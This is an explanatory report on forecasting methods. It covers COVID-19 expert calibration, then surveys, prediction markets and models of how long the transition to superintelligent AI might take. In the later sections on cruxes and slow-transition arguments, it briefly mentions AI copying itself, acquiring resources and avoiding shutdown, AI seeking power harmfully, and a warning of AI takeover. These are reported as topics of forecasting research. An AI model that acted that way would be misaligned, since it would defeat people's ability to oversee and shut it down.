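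The experts were better at recognising how serious the pandemic could become. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the pool gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. A model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort to compile state data, counted 336,802 deaths in 2020. In all five of the pool's forecasts of this number, the median was too low but the range contained the actual count. These forecasts are weak evidence of calibration because all five were about the same outcome.

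The experts also had to estimate the share of infections that tests had detected, which nobody could observe. Their medians were between 6% and 16%, close to the estimates from computer models available at the time. Some later estimates suggest that the share may have been as low as 0.1% in early March. The experts may have relied on the models, so the agreement cannot be treated as independent confirmation. AI forecasters face a similar uncertainty about the present, since they have to estimate how much AI is already speeding up research.

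McAndrew and Reich also tried weighting experts by their performance, but this did not significantly improve on equal weights because experts who did well in one week often did badly in another. The pool was more consistent, ranking in the top half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. Its average rank was better than that of any expert who completed at least ten surveys.

### Experts and laypeople in Britain

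In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to forecast the pandemic's effects by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The organisers recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

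| | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts' ranges containing the outcome | Laypeople's ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

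The experts were overconfident on every question, but much less so than laypeople. Skill with numbers explained only part of the gap. Even among laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test, only 10% to 27% of ranges contained the outcome.

Most people underestimated deaths and infections, while laypeople greatly overestimated how deadly each infection was. The four questions are not independent tests, because Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate. An error in that rate would affect two of the "true" answers. They also asked for the best estimate before the range, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow.

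Experts do not always beat practised forecasters. Recchia and colleagues note that a group on Metaculus appeared to do better than infectious-disease modellers on several questions about COVID-19. The result was mixed for US deaths in 2020. In early May, the experts' median was 256,000, with an 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. Metaculus users had a median of 197,000 and a range of 120,000 to 460,000. The experts' median was closer to the actual number, but the Metaculus range was less than a third as wide and still contained that number.

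Computer models are another alternative. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises two studies in which people forecast COVID-19 cases better than the models selected for comparison, but forecast deaths worse than a combination of models. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so recent data may be a better guide to future deaths than to future cases, which would favour the models.

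### Forecasting growth that people can slow

A small error in the estimated speed of exponential growth soon becomes a large error in the forecast number of cases. Suppose cases double every three days, but a forecaster thinks they double every four. After one week, the forecast is 33% too low, and after four weeks it is 80% too low. This helps explain how competent modellers could misjudge the number of cases so badly in March 2020.

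The error is smaller if the forecaster estimates how long growth will take. Cases that double every three days take about 30 days to grow a thousandfold, while the forecaster would expect about 40 days. The estimate is a third too long, however many doublings are involved. This is a reason to ask experts how long the AI transition will take rather than how capable AI will be on a given date.

But this advantage depends on growth continuing until it reaches the higher milestone. If a lockdown stops an outbreak at 500 times its original size, it may never reach 1,000 times. An expert who gives only three percentiles for the length of the AI transition, with the 95th at 20 years, cannot express a 10% chance that governments will stop it indefinitely. Organisers therefore need to ask separately for the probability that the higher milestone is never reached.

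Forecasters underestimated COVID-19 but overestimated the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which four of seven "best case" forecasts for Ebola still predicted more deaths than occurred. The projections of antibiotic resistance for 2013 were also too high. Organisers therefore can't correct a panel's forecasts by moving them all in the same direction, but wider ranges would have helped in all three cases.

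One way to deal with people's reactions is to ask for separate forecasts under different policies. McAndrew and Reich did this for three US states that were starting to lift restrictions. In Texas, the pooled forecast was a daily average of 1,358 cases in mid-June if the state continued to reopen and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and the forecast for reopening was off by 23%, compared with 54% for the other.

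The results for Georgia and Washington are harder to interpret. Georgia had begun to reopen but extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk, and Washington reopened 25 of its 39 counties. McAndrew and Reich matched both states to the scenario with tighter restrictions, for which the forecasts were also more accurate. A reader could reasonably have classified Georgia the other way, which would have made the panel look much less accurate. Anyone who asks an AI panel about a transition "without government intervention" would need to state beforehand whether, for example, a six-month licensing delay counts as intervention.

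### Seed questions about facts and about the future

Organisers can score experts immediately if the seed questions have published answers, but experts may remember the answers or look them up. Seed questions about the future avoid this problem and are more like the target questions, though organisers have to wait for the outcomes.

One seed question in the WHO study asked for the rate of *Campylobacter* infections in the European Union in 2012, as the European Food Safety Authority would report it in a forthcoming publication. The infections had already happened, but the experts could not yet look up the rate. Such a question is a useful compromise that tests how well experts understand the recent past, and the organisers know roughly when the answer will appear. It does not test whether experts can foresee how people will react to an event, because the data already reflect those reactions.

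Weekly forecasts of COVID-19 did test this, but they would have made poor seed questions on their own. The early forecasts were nearly all too low for the same reason. Calleo studied this problem of dependent seeds. Experts also improved, or at least the task became easier, so weights based on forecasts from February and March could have been out of date by May.

Success on a short-range seed may also be a poor guide to accuracy on long-range forecasts. In the survey of 16 March, the typical expert did worse on that week's cases than a benchmark that spread probability evenly over the range of the experts' answers. The typical expert beat the equivalent benchmark on deaths by the end of the year, although that benchmark was easier to beat because the experts' answers covered a very wide range. Still, anyone who judged the group only by its one-week forecasts would have had little reason to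 trust its warning about the rest of the year.

Organisers also have to specify whose figures will settle a question. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 379,705 deaths from COVID-19 in 2020, about 13% more than the COVID Tracking Project. If an expert's 95th percentile had been 350,000, only the CDC's count would have exceeded it. In the study of antibiotic resistance, the organisers warned experts that the set of laboratories reporting data could change from year to year, and asked them to allow for this in their ranges.

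## What surveys and forecasters say about the length of the transition

Most forecasters of advanced AI give a date for a single milestone. Few organisations have asked them how long AI would take to get from one milestone to the next, and those that did chose different milestones and very different respondents.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people, including conference participants and some of the most cited authors in AI, how likely machines would be to surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of human-level AI, and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The results depended a lot on who answered, and the medians among the most cited authors were only 5% and 50%.

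The mean answer for two years, which is what an equally weighted linear pool would give, was 19%. This is almost twice the median, because a minority thought a fast transition quite likely.

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers similar questions since 2016. Its respondents count from the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, in the stricter sense of AI that beats human workers at every task. The median answers below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

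| After high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

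AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, but it put these questions to random subsets of them, and only about 280 to 300 people answered each one.

Answers about the length of the transition hardly changed in seven years, while the aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have thought that recent progress was little evidence about how fast AI would improve beyond the human level. Or respondents without a model of the transition may have picked round numbers, in which case the median would move only when many of them changed their answers.

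Two probabilities are too few to define a distribution, but they give a rough idea of the typical length. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, AI Impacts' figures of a 10% chance within 2 years and a 60% chance within 30 years imply a median of about 19 years. Müller and Bostrom's figures imply about 12. The AI Impacts survey starts from a higher level of ability, which should shorten the transition, but its endpoint is also more demanding because it includes all professions instead of most.

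AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was about even in all three surveys, though only narrowly in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% of respondents in the 2016 survey thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% thought the chance about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

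The argument is only that the feedback loop could have this effect. A researcher can accept that and still expect something to prevent it, so these answers are not forecasts of a transition within five years.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, contains the most recent results. Its full title describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers answered in 2024, so they could not take account of later evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

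About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but people within a group may still be more likely to respond if they expect dramatic progress.

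### How wording moves the answers

The 2023 survey's median dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Using these as the two milestones would give a transition of 69 years, even though the milestones are almost the same.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests possible reasons for the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation likely to be among the last replaced. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when machines could do the work.

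The answer format had a large effect too. Researchers who named a year for each of several probabilities gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance within 17 years, while those who named a probability for each of several years gave it an even chance within 34 years. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gave them equal weight.

AI Impacts' questions about the length of the transition all used fixed periods of 2 and 30 years. If fixed periods lead to longer estimates here, as they do elsewhere, researchers would have given shorter transitions when asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance.

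AI Impacts also used a less direct method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance AI had covered in their own area since they started working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This modestly supports the earlier date, since the same people supplied both estimates.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range summarizes what the researchers believed better than either median date does.

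The term "intelligence explosion" does not specify how long the transition would take. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, defines it as a cycle in which AI systems build better successors, each round quicker and more successful than the one before, so that capabilities grow exponentially. Growth is exponential even if every doubling takes the same time, but the transition would be much shorter if the doublings sped up. Two researchers could therefore both expect an intelligence explosion and disagree by years about how long it would take.

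### Metaculus forecasts of the interval

A Metaculus question by casens asks how much time will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. In mid-2026, the combined forecast of 357 people had a median of 28 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 8 months to almost 10 years. The median had been 33 months in October 2025. Earlier, when 283 people had answered, it was 42 months, and the combined forecast put an 11% probability on more than 50 years.

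Metaculus users and the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were forecasting almost separate parts of the transition. The Metaculus forecast ends when an AI matches the best human in every field, which Metaculus counts as superintelligence, and the AI Impacts questions start close to that point. Metaculus users give nearly an even chance that their part will take less than two years, while the researchers gave a 10% chance that theirs would.

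Someone could therefore accept both forecasts and expect AI to take about two years to match the best humans, then two decades to become vastly better than them. That would be odd, because progress would have to slow sharply just as AI became able to do all the research. The groups probably have different expectations, but these two results can't be used to measure how much they differ.

Metaculus users' forecasts have become more consistent with each other. Adding 28 months to their median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives superintelligence in January 2030. That is still ten months before their date for "general" AI, the harder version of AGI, but in October 2025 the gap was three years.

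### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, with a sample of the public for comparison. The institute can survey the same people again, which lets it distinguish changes in opinion from changes in the panel's membership. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, the experts' expected level rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.4.

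The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 survey wave, the average expert gave a 35% chance that AI in 2040 would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans.

This wave also included a question about AGI. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same article describes a harder milestone, a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. Progress from the 90th percentile to the top is part of the transition, though the difference between the two milestones may seem small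 for a date in 2050.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming it did, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. If that is included, the typical expert would reach a 50% chance in about 2057.

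LEAP's panelists vote on whether AGI has arrived, and more than half have to agree that it exists. The institute used a related method for its scenarios of AI in 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose this scenario as the closest match to reality, and the experts' average answer was 23%.

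The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that the panelists had forecast other people's opinions rather than the chance of rapid progress. Suppose an expert is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid. The expert should answer 23% despite giving the full rapid scenario no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, and would give the same answer. The institute corrected its report, and in the 2026 wave it also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive.

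Voting lets a panel settle questions for which no measurement exists, but it could badly distort the recorded length of a short transition. If the panelists need a year to agree that AGI exists, the recorded start will be a year late. This hardly matters if the transition takes 20 years, but a nine-month transition would end before the panel agreed that it had started.

### How the AI Futures Model produces an interval

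The AI Futures Project builds its estimate of the transition's length in three stages, from estimates of several smaller quantities, rather than asking anyone for the length directly.

The first stage ends with the automated coder. To estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires, the modellers extend the trend in METR's measurements of time horizons and judge how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows. AI's contribution to research brings the date forward, while limits on chips, investment or energy push it back.

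A superhuman AI researcher also needs research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The length of this second stage depends on how good AI's taste is when it takes over coding, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research. Faster coding helps little if experiments have to wait for computing power.

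In the third stage, AI does all the research. Its research taste improves, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this difficulty, superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, the acceleration fades and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence.

Data determine only some of the quantities in the model. The modellers use judgment for the rest, giving each a range of possible values. Each simulation draws one value for every quantity and calculates when AI reaches each milestone. The transition length is the time between two of these milestones in that simulation.

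The median length of the transition can be very different from the gap between the median dates. Suppose three simulations put the automated coder in 2029, 2032 and 2045, and superintelligence in 2030, 2042 and 2047. The median dates are ten years apart, but the transitions take one, ten and two years, so the median length is two years.

With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own forecasts were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which might start to matter after about a year. AI researchers might also switch to projects that need less computing power. These points are reasonable, but 17 percentage points of the three-year forecast came from judgment outside the model.

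The model is also weaker at the superhuman end of the transition, because it tracks how well AI does AI research, while superintelligence means exceeding the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The modellers describe their conversion from one to the other as very rough.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

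| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI adds to their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods give a date for the superhuman AI researcher but little information about what follows, because they ignore further acceleration from automation. The AI Futures Model includes that acceleration. Lifland and colleagues kept its existing parameter ranges and discarded the simulations in which AI was not speeding up progress by about the right amount in November 2026.

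This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is basically right. But the new forecast relies on simulations that the group had considered very unlikely less than three months earlier. If the model's structure is wrong, those simulations may match METR's estimate by chance and predict the rest of the transition poorly. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion.

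Their final forecasts were a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The superhuman AI researcher did not yet exist when they published on 10 November 2026, so if TED-AI arrives before 2028, it will come less than 14 months after the superhuman AI researcher. The forecasts therefore imply at least a 35–65% chance of a gap that short. The whole transition would take longer, because superintelligence is a higher milestone than TED-AI.

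Other people changed their dates at about the same time. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Neither forecast gives a transition length, because neither includes a date for the lower milestone. Many of the November updates were reactions to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

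### Tom Davidson's models

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, built an earlier model that uses a different pair of milestones. His Full Takeoff Model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The transition runs from when AI can do 20% of them to when it can do all of them.

The modeller first estimates how much more effective compute AI needs at the end of this interval than at the beginning. If it needs a thousand times more, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition would take three years without help from AI. Automation shortens it, because each task that AI takes over adds to the research effort and makes effective compute grow faster.

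The result is very sensitive to these growth rates. With Davidson's original parameters, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer data the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson and Houlden later modelled how far AI could speed up its own progress through better software, without additional computing power. They based their model mainly on how quickly AI developers had learned to get the same performance from less computing power. The AI Futures Project prefers to model research taste, which it expects to be the main driver of this acceleration. Taste may well be more relevant, but computing efficiency is easier to measure.

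Lifland and colleagues also used a simple model of Davidson's in November 2026. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Much of the disagreement is about whether they can. An expert who thinks there is a 50% chance that they can should use the one-year forecast only for that case, and make a separate forecast for the case where they can't.

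### Reasons to expect a slow transition

The most important argument for a slow transition is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A company with millions of automated researchers would still have a limited number of chips to test their ideas on. For this reason, improvements in coding matter less and less in the AI Futures Model. If better judgment about which experiments to run can't make up for the shortage of chips, progress depends on the supply of computing power. In the example above, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes three years if it grows tenfold a year, but more than six if it grows threefold.

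Data could also limit progress. The December 2025 model assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thought that modelling data separately would probably move the forecast for the automated coder somewhat later, especially if AI could not rely on data generated by other AI systems. A data shortage that continued after the automated coder arrived would also lengthen the transition.

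Daniel Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods because AI had overcome so many supposed barriers in the previous decade. He still found two limits plausible, that current systems can't keep learning while they work and that they need far more data than people do to learn the same thing. Either could lengthen the transition if AI first became very good at coding, where practice data are plentiful, and then struggled in fields where data are scarce.

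Lifland's points about hardware and less compute-intensive research partly answer these arguments, but they depend on how long the transition has already lasted. New chip factories might restart progress that stalls after two years, but they can't do so after only three months. Arguments about hardware therefore matter mainly for estimating the chance that the transition takes three years instead of ten, and less for estimating the chance that it takes a few months.

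Some researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion altogether. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* found that researchers remain divided over whether one is possible, and pointed to the field's reputation for failing to deliver on big promises. Paul Christiano, who wrote *Takeoff speeds*, a well-known argument for a slow transition, has since changed his expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon in November 2026 and warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

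### No weights based on calibration

None of these sources reports weighting respondents by measured calibration. For dates, AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's answers and averages the curves, which amounts to an equally weighted linear pool; for the interval, it reports medians. The AI Futures Project publishes its authors' individual forecasts. Metaculus records its users' accuracy, but its pages for the interval don't indicate that the published median uses those records as weights.

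LEAP comes closest because it reports superforecasters' answers separately. But their record is mostly on geopolitical questions, and LEAP reports a plain median or average within each group.

AI Impacts could not easily add performance weights to its old surveys. It asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, and some of the answers are now known, but each researcher answered for only four tasks, fewer than half the usual number of seed questions. Although the survey covers thousands of people, each gave too few answers to show whose estimates deserve more weight.

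## A pilot study of AI-driven acceleration and the problem of deep disagreement

Surveys show how much AI forecasters disagree but rarely explain why. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the reasons in a pilot study in August 2025. They used conditional questions, where people make a forecast on the assumption that something else has happened. If two groups disagree about an outcome but give similar forecasts once both assume the same fact, their disagreement was mostly about that fact. If the gap remains, they may have a deep disagreement, meaning they hold different models of how the world works.

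The participants were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in an AI-related field, and three had research experience in machine learning. METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general, and that some of the combined figures are fragile because answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth largest, so it can move a long way if one person changes their answer.

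### What counts as a threefold acceleration

The main question was about effective compute. METR compares an older model with a newer one by asking how much more computing power the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer one, given only the algorithms of their own time and about three months to adapt them. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

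Participants gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. "Threefold" refers to the speed of exponential growth. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold in total, and a threefold acceleration would mean growing a thousandfold a year. A transition that needs a thousand times more effective compute would then take one year instead of three. Participants forecast only the pace of progress, so calculating a transition length from their answers would also require an estimate of how much effective compute separates the two milestones.

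The deadline also matters. If the two years must end before 2029, they have to start by the beginning of 2027. If progress continued at its old pace throughout 2027, it would have to run at five times that pace in 2028 to fit six years of progress into two. Even if the pace doubled in 2027, it would have to reach four times the old pace in 2028. (Double is roughly the speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, though against a more recent baseline.) A forecaster who expected an extremely fast transition to begin in late 2028 could therefore have given this question a low probability.

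Effective compute is hard to measure when two models differ greatly in ability. Researchers have often compared models by how well they predict text, but this misses improvements from later training, such as training a model to reason. The pilot instead relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. METR saw signs in the written explanations that participants understood the definitions differently, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording.

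### What changed the forecasts

The median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought the supply of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
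| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption about month-long projects narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their estimates. METR concluded that seeing whether AI reaches this level would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) obscures which group moved by saying that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18%, which is below the experts' original figure.

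The experts may have barely changed their forecasts because they were already almost certain that AI would reach this level, or because they thought that reaching it would make little difference. For example, two experts could both forecast a 20% chance of acceleration overall and 20.5% if the assumption holds. If one gives the assumption a 97% chance, their forecast if it fails would be about 4%. If the other gives it a 50% chance, theirs would be 19.5%. Organisers can distinguish the two explanations by asking experts how likely the assumption is and what they would forecast if it turned out false.

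By the same arithmetic, a superforecaster who held both of the group's median views, 8% overall and 18% under the assumption, could give the assumption at most a 44% chance. This is only a rough guide, because the two medians may come from different people.

An expert could also reasonably think that automation would not speed up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. The same review says that AI companies hold the best evidence on this, such as internal measures of productivity.

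Other assumptions were less useful. Neither group learned much from assuming that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many participants already expected this by 2027. One participant pointed out that the benchmark does not seem to capture novelty and open-ended planning, which may matter a lot for speeding up research.

Participants also considered a case in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This makes METR's conclusion less convincing, because some of the disagreement seems to be about what automated researchers could achieve rather than whether they will exist.

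*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) places the pilot's forecasts beside one from May 2026 by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The forecasts are not directly comparable, since a system might be able to build its successor but take as long as people do. Clark's forecast is closer to the pilot's assumptions about AI's research ability than to its question about acceleration. The same paper reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a quarter of a working month.

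### The gap over social effects

The pilot also covered four extreme events, chosen as signs that AI was transforming or destabilising society. They included world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. The relative increases were similar, so they did little to narrow the gap. If both groups doubled their estimates, 18% would become 36% and 0.5% would become 1%, and the gap would widen from 17.5 percentage points to 35.

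According to METR, the experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied AGI, and that AGI would cause a massive change in energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether it implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use so much, because of physical and technical barriers and because people would intervene. To separate these two disagreements, a survey could add a question that assumes a clearly defined AGI. The choice of milestones also matters, because if the higher milestone is a change in the physical world, a forecaster can expect AI's abilities to grow very quickly and still expect a long transition.

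### General-knowledge scores

Participants also answered general-knowledge questions with probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's full write-up covers how participants' AI forecasts varied with their accuracy on these questions, but METR's summary does not include the result.

Even a strong relationship would be difficult to interpret. Superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, so they might well do better on general knowledge. Low forecasts of acceleration would then be associated with high accuracy simply because superforecasters tended to give low forecasts. Comparing people within each group would avoid this problem but leave only 8 or 10 people in each comparison. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs also found that accuracy on almanac questions did not predict experts' performance in their own field.

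Superforecasters do not always expect slower progress than experts, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, and the experts tended to expect more progress where they differed. But in spring 2026, the institute found that superforecasters expected faster progress on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of these tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. An organiser who wants both fast and slow forecasts on a panel should therefore ask candidates what they expect instead of relying on their job titles.

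### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If people disagree because they have not heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should help. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

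They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were AI experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

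Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Even these changes did not all come from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

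Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues found differences in worldview instead. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones, such as humans, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

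The project recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so its results are weak evidence of how a typical researcher would respond to eight weeks of debate. They still give reason to doubt that a few days of discussion would bring a panel to agreement on how long the AI transition will take.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their views the most. Most of these would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Theoretical arguments had not persuaded the sceptics, but many would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned participants would worry less if AI progressed for years without showing these abilities.

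Yet the answer would probably narrow the disagreement only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that it would reduce the expected gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Forecasters may change their minds a lot, but they cannot expect to move in a particular direction on average. In one of the paper's illustrations, someone who puts the risk at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of evidence that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Without that evidence, their estimate would rise to 29.7%. The average, weighted by probability, is still 25%, because anyone who expected to become less worried on average should already be less worried.

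Most of the best cruxes differed between the groups. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about AI alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes for both groups. This limits the usefulness of seed questions, because if both sides give similar forecasts for the next few years, they will score similarly, and performance weights will not favour either side's view of the more distant future.

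Both groups thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that AI would by then exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045. This 405-year gap reflects views about AI's power as well as its ability, so it does not measure a difference in expected transition length. Still, one of the main disagreements Rosenberg and colleagues identified was over how long AI would take to far exceed humans in every relevant domain.

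New evidence can reduce disagreement among forecasters when it bears directly on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts about a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. Participants said beforehand how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. Their forecasts converged considerably after they saw the results and each other's answers, though it is unclear how much each contributed.

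### The case against combining the answers

Some researchers think organisers should not combine experts' judgments when the experts disagree deeply. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Experts often learn from the same teachers and papers, so ten people who agree may provide little more evidence than one. The adversarial collaboration lends this concern some support, because one highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

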